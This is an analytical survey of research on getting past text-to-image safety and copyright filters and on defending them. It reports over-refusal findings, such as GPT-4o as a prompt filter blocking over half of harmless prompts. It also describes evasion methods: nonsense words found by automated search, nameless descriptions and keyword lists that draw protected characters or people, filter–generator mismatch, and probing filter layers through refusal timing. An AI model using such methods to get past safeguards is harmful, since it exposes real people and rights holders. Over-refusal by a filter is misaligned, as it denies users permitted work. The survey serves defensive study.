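A string can also be close to a concept in embedding space without resembling its name. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 responded to certain gibberish strings as if they were words. One string often produced birds. Another produced insects in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis suspected that the first string's embedding lay close to that of "bird", but they could not check because they could only send requests and look at the resulting images. They warned that such strings might get past text filters, but stressed that reliable ones were hard to find.

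Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, considered the phrase "hidden vocabulary" potentially misleading because it suggests that the model had invented its own language. Millière's explanation was that the generator may have been responding to pieces of real words, since the bird string began with the same subwords as the scientific names of two bird families.

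Millière also showed that people could compose such words on purpose, which makes the words a more practical threat to blocklists than gibberish found by chance. But the words did not transfer reliably between models. Some worked on both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E mini, an unrelated and simpler generator, but one that produced butterflies on DALL·E 2 produced mushrooms on DALL·E mini.

In 2023, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that an algorithm had found nonsense words that produced sexual and violent images on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion despite the filters. PetaPixel's *Researchers Say NSFW AI Images Can be Generated by Nonsense Prompts* reports that the published examples produced no such images when the outlet tried them in DALL·E. It does not name the version used, so a new model or a changed filter could explain the failure. Either kind of update may make a nonsense word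 useless, but this helps defenders only a little because an attacker can use an automated search to find another.

Later experiments tested how much meaning the letters carry. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, built 648 made-up words from letters that people associate with spiky or rounded shapes. They measured whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion placed each word towards the spiky or the rounded end of a scale. The AUC was 0.77 for CLIP and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion, so the letters influenced where the models placed the words. The effect was hard for people to see. Participants who matched pairs of generated images to pairs of these words were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

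In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) tested whether made-up words produce consistent pictures. Fraser compared 200 words built from English sound clusters, such as the "sn" in "snout" and "sniff", with 100 random but pronounceable ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 images for each word. A word's score was the share of its images whose closest match, among all the experiment's 5,664 images, came from the same word. Scores averaged 0.371 for the words with meaningful clusters and 0.209 for the random ones.

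Several of the most consistent "invented" words were real words or resembled them. Of the seven cluster-based words with a perfect score, Fraser disqualified four because they contained or resembled existing words or names. Both random words with perfect scores were also real: one refers to figures in Hindu tradition and the other is part of a parrot's name. Two of the three remaining cluster-based words could also have been rejected, since they contain "crash" and "broom" and Fraser had rejected others for containing "crash" and "groom". The evidence therefore fits Millière's explanation, that the images come largely from real words, better than the idea that sound alone creates a picture.

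A made-up word may resemble several real ones, so its embedding can fall between their concepts. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) examined what Stable Diffusion draws from such in-between embeddings. They took 1,000 random pairs of nouns, mixed each pair's embeddings in varying proportions, and generated ten images from each mixture. When the two nouns were mixed equally, 62 per cent of pairs gave at least two images in which software detected both concepts. Some images put the concepts in the same scene, like a calf in a cave, while others merged them, like a spider with armour. When one noun made up nine-tenths of the mixture, it was always detected, and blends appeared for only 14 to 26 per cent of pairs.

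If faces behave in the same way, a small shift away from a person's embedding would usually leave the likeness intact, and a larger one would produce a mixture that only partly resembles them. However, the experiment used nouns, and its software only had to detect a calf or a spider, not a particular calf. The made-up words in the earlier studies also evoked categories, such as birds or butterflies. It is harder for a word to evoke one person's face. Someone with the model's weights can search directly for a suitable embedding instead of a word, and this method can also recover the likenesses of people whom a developer has tried to erase from the model.

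## Describing a person without the name

A description doesn't contain any form of the name, so even a blocklist that catches misspellings won't match it. Someone who wants Tobin Quell can ask for a one-eyed lighthouse keeper in a brass diving helmet. All of those words also appear in innocent requests, so blocking them would block those requests too.

### How harmless words single someone out

Each trait in a description rules out some candidates. Suppose a generator can draw a million different figures, of whom one in 50 keeps a lighthouse, one in 100 has one eye and one in 200 wears a diving helmet. If the traits are independent, one figure in 50 × 100 × 200, or one in a million, has all three. A trait shared by a fraction p of the candidates supplies −log₂ p bits of information, and singling out one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits, or about 20 for a million. Real traits overlap, since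 lighthouse keepers and people in diving helmets both tend to be near the sea, so a description needs more of them.

A generator often needs far less, because it draws the kind of picture that went with similar words in its training data rather than looking for the one figure who fits. Suppose that data holds ten million captioned pictures, of which 2,000 show Quell. If 30 per cent of the Quell captions mention both a lighthouse and a diving helmet, and one in 200,000 of the other captions does, there are 600 matching pictures of Quell and 50 others. Quell is then in 92 per cent of the matching pictures, and a generator that reproduced these proportions would draw him about nine times in ten. This holds even though many real men may have posed in a diving helmet beside a lighthouse, because the training data contains hardly any of them. If the data held only 20 pictures of Quell, he would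 be in 6 of 56 matching pictures, and the same words would usually produce someone else.

### Fifty characters

Later work on indirect anchoring builds on *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 50 well-known characters from 18 studios, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and counted how many a generator would produce from each kind of prompt. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, judged the images. Six of the researchers also labelled 200 images, and GPT-4V agreed with their majority verdict on 82.5 per cent of them.

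GPT-4V's errors were probably mostly missed characters. When the researchers replaced three letters of each name at random, it reported a character in one of 50 pictures. If it had wrongly found a character in 17.5 per cent of the pictures without one, it would have reported about nine.

Most of the tests used Playground v2.5, an image generator that the researchers ran themselves. It produced about 60 per cent of the characters when the prompt contained the name, and about 48 per cent when the prompt was a 60-word description that GPT-4 had written without the name. A separate set of three runs with descriptions averaged 42 per cent (21 of 50 characters). Replacing one random letter of the name reduced the result to 16 per cent (8 of 50), so on this generator a description was a better substitute for the name than a random misspelling.

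The two-word prompt "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Nintendo's Mario consistently. Neither word describes his appearance, but the generator added the moustache, cap and overalls.

He and colleagues also compared several kinds of keyword. The most effective were words that often appear alongside the character's name in LAION, a public collection of web images and captions that developers have used to train many generators. Five of these words produced almost as many characters as a 60-word description, and twenty produced more. Words that accompany the name in text-only collections were mostly less effective, probably because generators learn to link words to images from captions, while an article about Mario can discuss his games' sales without describing how he looks.

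DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named the characters, but some descriptions got past its safeguards and produced images of the characters. The researchers show examples but don't report how often this happened.

In a second study, *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked five people whether generated images resembled six famous characters. Prompts that named the character succeeded nearly every time, while the success rate for descriptions ranged from 6 per cent, for Mario on SDXL-Turbo, to 100 per cent, for Spider-Man on Midjourney. Descriptions of Iron Man worked 92 per cent of the time on Microsoft Designer and 52 per cent on ChatGPT, though both services used DALL·E 3. A success rate for one character on one system is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another character or system.

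### Rewriting and negative prompts

He and colleagues then tested two defences on Playground v2.5. In the first, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt under instructions, modelled on DALL·E's, to describe a different character. Rewriting alone cut the number of detected characters from 30 to 14. In their Mario example, the new prompt dropped the name but kept the moustache, red cap and blue overalls, so it still described him. Rewrites that failed contained more of the character's top five LAION keywords than rewrites that worked (0.67 on average against 0.39).

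The second defence was a negative prompt, a text that the generator steers away from. Generators of this type start from random noise and refine it in steps. At each step the generator makes one prediction, p, from the prompt and another, n, from the negative prompt. It then uses

n + w(p − n)

where w sets the strength. Take w = 3 and imagine a single number for "wears a diving helmet", which is 0.8 in p. If the negative prompt is blank and gives 0.1, the result is 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.2, a strong push towards the helmet. If the negative prompt is "Tobin Quell" and gives 0.9, the result is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. (Real predictions concern the noise in the image and have no entry labelled "helmet", but the arithmetic is the same.)

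The table gives the average number of characters detected, out of 50.

| Negative prompt | Prompt with the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Negative prompts did little while the name remained in the prompt, which the formula may explain. If the prompt and the negative prompt both consist only of the name, p − n is zero and the generator uses n, which is still its prediction for that character.

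With the combination, users still got roughly what they had asked for. The researchers scored whether each image showed the general kind of subject, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey Mouse. The score was 0.75 for the unprotected prompts and 0.81 for the full combination. On three other image generators, the combination left between two and five characters. It was weaker on the video generator VideoFusion, where 11 remained.

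When the user gave a description instead of the name, adding the name as a negative prompt cut the count from 21 to 10. But the provider first has to work out which name to add, and these tests assumed that it could.

### Newer models

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, run at Sony AI in March 2026. Sony AI's parent company owns film and game characters. The test covered 14 image generators, including Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, and 201 celebrities, characters and company logos. A small language model wrote the nameless prompts, either as descriptions of about 30 or 60 words or as lists of keywords. A vision-language model then judged whether each image contained any recognisable celebrity, character or logo.

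On average across all 14 systems, about half of the prompts with a name gave a recognisable result, compared with 27 to 28 per cent of those without one. The systems refused only 7 to 8 per cent of the prompts without a name.

A system that blocks names well may still let descriptions through. Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Titan Image G2 both refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or character. When given 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains instead, Titan refused 66 per cent and produced a recognisable character for 17 per cent. Gen-4 Image refused 18 per cent and produced a recognisable character for 43 per cent. The error codes don't show whether Titan's advantage came from its prompt check or its output check.

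There is less evidence for video. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that tricks already known from other generators still got Sora 2 to produce Nintendo characters and real people's likenesses after OpenAI tightened its safeguards.

### Costumes and faces

The Sony test is also the best check on whether findings about characters apply to real people. These are the averages for the nameless prompts, in per cent.

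| Subject | Recognisable, 60-word description | Recognisable, keywords | Refused, 60-word description | Refused, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 48 | 47 | 15 | 15 |
| Other cartoon and comic characters | 27 | 27 | 9 | 8 |
| Game characters | 28 | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| Logos | 31 | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Celebrities | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Descriptions produced superheroes about six times as often as celebrities. The systems refused celebrity prompts less often than superhero prompts, so refusals can't account for the gap. Flux.1-dev, which the researchers ran without a filter, produced a recognisable likeness for 59 per cent of the superhero descriptions and 4 per cent of the celebrity descriptions.

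A costume is easy to describe because its parts have names. Faces are harder because they differ in small proportions that everyday language has hardly any words for. The short description of the actor Daniel Craig in the Sony test covered his build, hair, eyes, jaw and stubble, and it would fit many men.

Still, the low figure for celebrities may understate the risk. The language model that wrote the descriptions was small and sometimes made mistakes, such as giving Wonder Woman golden hair, so a determined user could write better ones. Hoag and colleagues also suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output. In that case, the failures would come from the generator rather than the description, as when the Flux models tested by Alper and colleagues drew strangers for Casey Wilson's name. The model that judged the images also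 introduced errors, since it classified only 68 per cent of a separate set of test images correctly.

More importantly, these prompts mainly described appearance, and people often identify one another by what they have done. "The captain who lost the Harwick regatta" doesn't describe a face, but it can work much like a name if the captions beside the captain's photographs mention the regatta. One prompt that sometimes made OpenAI's early DALL·E 3 draw an unnamed celebrity was "a famous pop-star", which gives a role but no features. The attack system *PC²* (2026) uses political figures' backgrounds as well as their looks. Indirect anchoring therefore does apply to people, but the Sony figures are little evidence of how often a role or a biography would succeed on newer models.

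### Likeness that nobody requested

The pop-star prompt could come from a user who wants a particular singer or from one who wants an invented singer for a poster, and a prompt filter receives the same words from both. Drawing a different face would frustrate the first user but suit the second, so refusing the prompt is unnecessarily strict when the likeness is accidental.

Image generators can also accidentally produce likenesses of people who are not famous. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that an ordinary request for a T-shirt could make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce a real person's face. They trace this to print-on-demand shops, which paste many designs onto the same photograph of a person and caption the pictures with the same stock phrases. If a developer collects these pages for training, one face appears repeatedly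 beside a few everyday words. Software that removes duplicate pictures may keep many of them because the printed design differs each time.

The researchers tried 108 phrases for products, and 43 of them reproduced at least one recognisable stock image. Most of these images showed products, but several showed people. To see whether real users would encounter this, the researchers took 35 short prompts from public collections, all containing phrases they had tested. Fifteen reproduced a stock image. The researchers had chosen prompts that seemed likely to reproduce one, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1 reproduced stock images to a lesser extent.

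Restricting the training data to licensed pictures may not remove a likeness. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable images of Spider-Man and Darth Vader from a generator trained only on photographs licensed for reuse under Creative Commons. A photographer can license a picture of a fan in costume, and the generator can learn the costume from it. The prompts for these images did name the characters.

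*Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) proposes a remedy that suits users who had nobody particular in mind. The system generates several images and shows the user only the most generic one, defined as the one with the smallest average distance to the others. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

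Suppose a request for a lighthouse keeper yields four ordinary keepers and one Quell. If the ordinary keepers are 0.2 from one another and 0.7 from Quell, each ordinary keeper's average distance from the other four results is (3 × 0.2 + 0.7)/4 = 0.325. Quell's average is 0.7, so the method picks an ordinary keeper, which has the lower average. But if the request yields four Quells, 0.1 from one another, and one ordinary keeper, 0.7 from each of them, each Quell averages (3 × 0.1 + 0.7)/4 = 0.25 and the ordinary keeper averages 0.7, so the method picks a Quell.

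The second case is a real danger, since Chiba-Okabe and Su found that SDXL strongly associated the phrase "Italian plumber" with Mario. To counter this, they have a language model rewrite the request in many different ways and add negative prompts before generating the images. Compared with rewriting and negative prompts alone, their method more than halved the number of copyrighted characters when the user gave a name and almost eliminated them when the user didn't. However, the system must generate many images to show one.

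### Identification against concealment

In theory, deliberate description should fail against a good enough filter. A vague description fits too many people for the generator to produce the intended one. If a description is detailed enough to produce that person, a filter with the same information as the generator should also be able to identify them.

A vague description can lose the person, but a few words are sometimes enough. When Chiba-Okabe and Su gave SDXL the prompt "a bear", the results looked little like Winnie the Pooh, but the resemblance grew as they added his colour, build and shirt. In the tests by He and colleagues, ten keywords produced 14 of the 50 characters and twenty produced 28. Fifty keywords added only about two more, and in the Sony test 60-word descriptions did no better than 30-word ones, so most of the useful information evidently comes early. The two words "videogame,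 plumber" were enough for Mario because he is the character the generator draws by default. A filter could treat those words as a request for Mario and refuse it, but it would then also refuse everyone who wants some other plumber in a video game.

The claim that a filter can identify a person from a detailed description is better supported. In a test by He and colleagues, a language model judged whether each of 400 texts resembled a copyrighted character. It recognised 93.7 per cent of the 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of the 200 ordinary prompts. Because few requests describe a protected character, the wrong flags could still outnumber the correct ones. That would do little harm if a flag only triggered a negative prompt or a second check, but a lot if it triggered a refusal. The test was also easy because the characters were famous. Hoag and colleagues caution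 about their own prompts that a language model may find descriptions easier to recognise when another language model wrote them.

Lengthening the descriptions from 30 to 60 words seldom made commercial systems refuse more often. Titan was an exception, with refusals rising from 29 to 42 per cent. The average across all 14 systems barely changed.

A filter might block a description without identifying the person described. Google's Nano Banana refused 39 per cent of the short celebrity descriptions and 34 per cent of the long ones, but only 4 per cent of the keyword lists. A filter that reacts to any text that reads like a description of a real person would produce this pattern, although the researchers inferred the refusals from an unspecific error code. Such a filter would also block a novelist's request for a picture of an invented actor.

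The weakest assumption is that the filter and the generator have the same information. A language model trained on biographies and news reports may recognise a minor official whose face the generator never learned, and then the filter blocks a picture that would have shown a stranger. The reverse happens when a new character appears in the generator's training data but not in the filter's. A provider can narrow that gap by updating the filter or giving it a searchable database of descriptions. Neither would have helped the person in the T-shirt photograph. The generator learned to link that face to a few words about clothing from repeated shop pictures, and no description of the person would have mentioned that link.

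## Prompt classifiers, language-model checks and rewriting

Filters that respond to the meaning of a request can do better than a blocklist on both the nephew's birthday card and descriptions of Quell. To build one, developers train a classifier on labelled prompts, compare the prompt's embedding with those of blocked concepts, or have a language model judge the request. A language model can also rewrite the request instead of refusing it.

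### Trained classifiers

Many prompt classifiers are small language models that developers have trained further on prompts labelled "permitted" or "forbidden". In a simple version, the model turns a prompt into an embedding, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds the products and a constant. The result, z, can be any number, so the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The filter blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

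Because weights can be negative, signs of a harmless request can lower the score. A plain similarity score can't be lowered this way, which is why no similarity threshold could allow the nephew's card and still block a description of Quell. Suppose each embedding now has three numbers, a, b and c, where b is high for family celebrations and c is high for the sea, and training has produced the rule z = 4a − 6b + 2c − 1.

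| Request | Embedding | Similarity to the blocked name | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked name | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Nephew's card | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Description of Quell | (0.7, 0, 0.7) | 0.71 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary seascape | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier allows the card and blocks the name and the description. It also blocks an ordinary seascape unrelated to Quell. A classifier can make this mistake if its training examples showed Quell by the sea and included few harmless seascapes. More harmless examples would help, but someone has to collect them, and adding a person to the list may require retraining.

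*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a classifier with a keyword list on prompts known to produce forbidden images. Without a filter, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a forbidden image for 91 per cent of the prompts about political figures and 83 per cent of those about cartoon characters. The keyword list cut these figures to 18 and 3 per cent, while the classifier cut them only to 31 and 59 per cent. The comparison favours the list, because the researchers compiled it to cover the benchmark's categories. The classifier was an existing one for "not safe for work" text and was not designed to detect copyrighted characters.

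Disguised prompts changed the ranking. When an automated attack replaced forbidden words with made-up strings, many prompts got past the keyword list. Of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tried, this one did worst against the classifier, because the strings kept enough of the forbidden meaning for the classifier to detect. Prompts in which a language model hinted at the forbidden subject through associations succeeded against the classifier much more often. A classifier therefore seems to improve on a keyword list more for altered words than for indirect descriptions.

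### Comparison with blocked concepts

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) designed *Latent Guard* to be as easy for providers to update as a blocklist. In their example, a provider using a classifier would have to retrain it to block the name of a newly elected US president. Latent Guard keeps a list of blocked concepts but compares embeddings instead of letters. It passes the output of the image generator's own text encoder through a small additional component that the researchers trained.

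That component deals with a problem of dilution. In "Quell rides a red bicycle", the name is only one word in five. If the name's embedding is (1, 0) and each of the other words is (0, 1), the average is (0.2, 0.8), and its cosine similarity to the name is only 0.24. Latent Guard instead gives each fragment of the prompt a weight that depends on its relevance to the blocked concept, a technique called attention. If fragment i has relevance score sᵢ, then

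weight of fragment i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Suppose the name scores 2.77 and the other four words score 0. Since e^2.77 is about 16 and e^0 is 1, the name's weight is 16/20, or 0.8. The weighted average is then (0.8, 0.2), and its similarity to the name is 0.97. Latent Guard repeats this for every concept on the list, and blocks the prompt if any similarity is above a threshold. (The real component also transforms the embeddings before it compares them.)

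To train it, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about 578 harmful concepts, then write a harmless near-copy of each prompt. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training moved each harmful prompt towards its concept and the harmless copy away from it. When they left harmless prompts out of training, the AUC for prompts containing synonyms of the blocked concepts fell from 0.91 to 0.61.

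They then tested several filters on 145 concepts that had not appeared in training. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of prompts each filter classified correctly.

| Filter | Concept named | Synonym used | Disguised by automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 90 | 48 | 49 |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 67 | 57 | 53 |
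| Language model | 75 | 76 | 86 |
| Latent Guard | 87 | 82 | 82 |

The blocklist was the best filter when the prompt named the concept, but it was no better than guessing when the prompt didn't, whereas Latent Guard lost only a few points. Latent Guard added about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, because the generator has to encode the prompt anyway. The language model took 383 milliseconds. On two collections of prompts from other researchers, Latent Guard's accuracy fell to 79 and 70 per cent, compared with 75 and 65 per cent for the language model.

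It is less clear how well the method would protect people, because the tests used concepts such as murder, not names. A synonym for "murder" usually conveys the whole meaning in a word or two, but a description of Quell identifies him through a combination of a lighthouse, a missing eye and a diving helmet, which are each harmless alone. The component may or may not learn to combine such clues. The results also give a single accuracy figure that covers both missed prompts and wrong refusals, so they don't show how many harmless requests a provider would wrongly refuse.

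### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge a request against a policy written in ordinary sentences, which the provider can change by editing the text. The model can also use what it learned about people and characters in training. The model that He and colleagues tested recognised most descriptions of famous characters and wrongly flagged few ordinary prompts.

Broader tests have produced many more wrong refusals. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark that Jin, Weng and colleagues presented at a 2025 computer-vision conference, compared twelve prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 forbidden ones, 2,000 of which came from an automated attack. The table shows results for nine of the filters, in per cent.

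| Filter | Forbidden prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Copyright prompts caught | Political or disinformation prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16 | 1.6 | 12 | 6 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83 | 14.6 | 45 | 76 |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63 | 2.2 | 28 | 43 |
| Google's moderation service | 76 | 9.6 | 30 | 64 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44 | 0.1 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 13.8 | 56 | 65 |
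| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77 | 6.7 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 54.8 | 88 | 94 |
| GPT-4o with examples | 87 | 28.7 | 67 | 88 |

GPT-4o caught the most forbidden prompts, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Giving it sample judgements roughly halved the wrong refusals but made it miss more copyright prompts. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall accuracy when given examples. But if 100 of every 10,000 requests were forbidden, it would catch 77 of them and refuse about 660 harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation service would catch only 44 but wrongly refuse about 14.

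The classifiers took between 17 and 31 milliseconds per prompt, and the word list took one millisecond. Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta built for moderation, took 1.4 seconds. Jin and colleagues give no times for GPT-4o or the commercial services. They also don't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged no prompts, forbidden or harmless. The model's underlying scores carried some information, so a poorly suited threshold or instruction is a likely cause.

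JailbreakDiffBench has no separate category for real people, so a prompt for an actor at a bus stop might count as harmless, while one for a politician in handcuffs might count as disinformation. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has a category for "political figures" but none for actors or private individuals. *InGuard* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark that covers pornography, gore and intellectual property. It also lacks a category for real people, but it includes harmless prompts written to come close to a forbidden category, where wrong refusals are most likely.

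The labels are also open to dispute. Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts. The annotators assigned 35 per cent of the prompts to a copyright category, which the original labels did not include, and judged another 36 per cent safe or irrelevant. A filter's score could therefore change from good to bad depending on which set of labels is used.

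Wrong refusals may be much rarer when prompts are not written to test the filter. In *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write image prompts, the generator Flux-Pro refused five of 7,200 prompts. Human experts judged all five safe.

### Where the filter and the generator differ

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) traces many evasions to the filter and the generator processing the same prompt separately and for different purposes. The filter decides whether the request is risky, while the generator converts it into guidance for a picture. They usually use different tokenizers, which split text into fragments, and different encoders. A change in wording can therefore remove the clues the filter depends on while keeping those the generator needs.

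For example, CLIP's text encoder responds mainly to the things a sentence mentions and much less to how the grammar connects them. A language model treats "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" as different events, but CLIP may give them nearly the same embedding, and a generator that depends on CLIP may draw either. If a filter bases its decision on a grammatical distinction that the generator ignores, that decision may not fit the image the user gets.

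Which requests a filter blocks can matter more than how many it blocks. Suppose a generator would draw Quell for 60 of 100 disguised requests, and a filter blocks 70 of the 100. If the filter is no more likely to block those 60 than the rest, it misses 30 per cent of them, so 18 pictures of Quell get through. It also blocks 28 requests that would have shown somebody else. A filter that blocks all 60 and ten others also blocks 70 requests, but it lets no pictures of Quell through and refuses only ten requests needlessly.

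Li and colleagues therefore recommend aligning the filter's representations with the generator's, or coordinating protection across the whole system. Latent Guard partly aligns them by using the generator's own encoder, but its additional component has a different objective, so some mismatch remains.

Whether a classifier or a language-model filter is harder to pass evidently depends on how someone has disguised the request. In *Mind the Gap*, Li and colleagues' altered prompts got past a classifier 75 per cent of the time and past ShieldGemma, Google's language-model filter, 49 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that ShieldGemma is consistently harder to pass because it assesses the intent of whole sentences. However, two of the five older attacks they tested for comparison got past ShieldGemma far more often than the classifier (59 against 34 per cent, and 32 against 3). The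 experiments used 150 prompts, most of them sexual and none chosen to test identity filters.

### Rewriting instead of refusing

A language model that rewrites requests can remove a misspelled name as well as a correct one, if it recognises the person. A mistaken rewrite is less annoying than a mistaken refusal because the user still gets a picture, but it can be harder to notice. For example, a birthday card for a nephew called Tobin might arrive without his name, and the user would not know why.

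Rewriting can also make a request milder. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, measured this in DALL·E 3 with an OpenAI moderation tool that scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a list of numbers and compared its length before and after rewriting:

change = (length after − length before) / length before

If there were only two categories, a prompt that scored (0.8, 0.6) would have a vector of length 1. A rewritten version that scored (0.16, 0.12) would have a length of 0.2, a change of −80 per cent. The two vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, which means that the theme is the same but less intense. For 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the median change in length was −84 per cent and the average was −64 per cent.

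Rewriting works less well for identity because the likeness can survive it, as in He and colleagues' Mario example. The mismatch between filter and generator also affects rewriting. DALL·E 3's rewriting instructions barred the names of public figures and copyrighted characters, but Villa and colleagues found sentences that the language model accepted as compliant and the image model treated as requests for the forbidden person. An openly available CLIP model gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 for two sentences about a politician that a language model interprets differently.

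### How DALL·E's layers behaved

OpenAI had published little about how the filters in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 worked together, so Villa and colleagues inferred their order partly from how long refusals took. A word lookup takes a fraction of a second, but a check on a finished image can't start until the image has been generated.

Villa and colleagues took 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 refused, including the names of political leaders, and altered their spelling. DALL·E 2 refused the correct spellings within a quarter of a second. It also refused every altered spelling, but more slowly. The simplest explanation is that the altered spellings got past a blocklist and a second filter stopped them. Villa and colleagues suggest that this filter may have compared embeddings, though they could not confirm it without access to the system.

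DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2's. The longer delay is consistent with DALL·E 3 rewriting the prompt before filtering it. Most refusals came within five seconds, but their number rose slightly at about 12.5 seconds, when an image would have been ready, which suggests that the system also checks the finished image. DALL·E 3 sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted the identical text, or the reverse. The researchers attribute this to the language model, which can rewrite the same request differently each time.

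The two systems also disagreed on 19 of the 84 problematic prompts given to both. Both accepted 47 and both refused 18. DALL·E 3 refused 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted, but accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 refused, so the newer filter was not simply a stricter version of the old one. In another test, the researchers took 100 of the most problematic prompts that DALL·E 3 had written and then used for images, and DALL·E 2 refused 23 of them.

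Villa and colleagues recommend that a company use the same filters on all its models, so that users cannot switch to a model with weaker filters. They also suggest that, before checking requests, the system translate them into a language that the filters handle well. A list of refused prompts would prevent users from getting a different answer by repeating a request, and its entries would expire so that a wrong refusal is not permanent. Other proposals limit what an outsider can learn, for example by hiding the rewritten prompt or delaying refusals until they take as long as successful requests. The delay would also make wrongly refused users wait longer to find out.

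### Eighteen weeks of political prompts

Most studies test filters at only one point in time, but Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, sent the same prompts to three commercial services every week from August to November 2024. They started with 200 news headlines about eight politicians, including Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden, from outlets of both high and low journalistic quality. If a politician had too few headlines, the researchers put that politician's name into a headline about the party's presidential candidate. GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph and then paraphrased that request, which made 400 prompts. Each service received 7,200 requests over 18 weeks.

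OpenAI's service, which used DALL·E 3, blocked 17 per cent of the requests, Stability AI's blocked 15 per cent, and StarryAI's blocked none. OpenAI generally blocked between 15 and 20 per cent each week, but Stability AI blocked almost nothing until the end of October, when its rate rose to about 64 per cent, 85 times that of the week before. The higher rate lasted until two weeks after the election. During that period, Stability AI blocked 96 per cent of requests about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5 per cent of those about the other politicians. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in its published policy, so a test in mid-October would have given a badly misleading picture of the service a week later.

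OpenAI's weekly blocking rate was steady, but the prompts it blocked varied from week to week. About 82 per cent of the prompts it blocked at least once were blocked in fewer than half the weeks. Across all the services, only three prompts were refused every time, one by OpenAI and two by Stability AI. The researchers also measured how closely blocking of the original prompts agreed with blocking of their paraphrases. Agreement was 0.96 for Stability AI but only 0.25 for OpenAI. They suspect that OpenAI's rewriting step changed the two versions in different ways.

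Agreement between OpenAI and Stability AI was lower still, at 0.10. Greene and colleagues describe this as the chance that one service blocked a request given that the other had, but their totals fit a slightly different measure: of the requests blocked by at least one service, the share blocked by both. OpenAI blocked 1,227 requests and Stability AI 1,063, and the two made the same decision in 74 per cent of cases. These figures imply that both blocked about 209 requests, out of roughly 2,080 blocked by at least one. If the services had blocked requests independently at those rates, both would have blocked about 181 of the same requests, so the overlap was only slightly greater than expected by chance.

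The services had different rules, and the study had no agreed list of requests they should refuse, so this inconsistency does not necessarily mean that one of the filters was wrong. The study measures how often and how consistently the services blocked requests, but it does not give a false positive rate or an attack success rate. In a later test reported in Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest and also found a "patchwork of restrictions".

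OpenAI's rewriting was far more consistent than its blocking. Every original prompt contained a politician's name, but only 1 per cent of the rewritten prompts did, mostly because the language model had used "Vance" as the first name of an unspecified man. In one rewritten prompt, Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a "Caucasian male politician" campaigning across the country. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and rewritten prompts never fell below 0.92, so this measure can stay high even when the name is removed.

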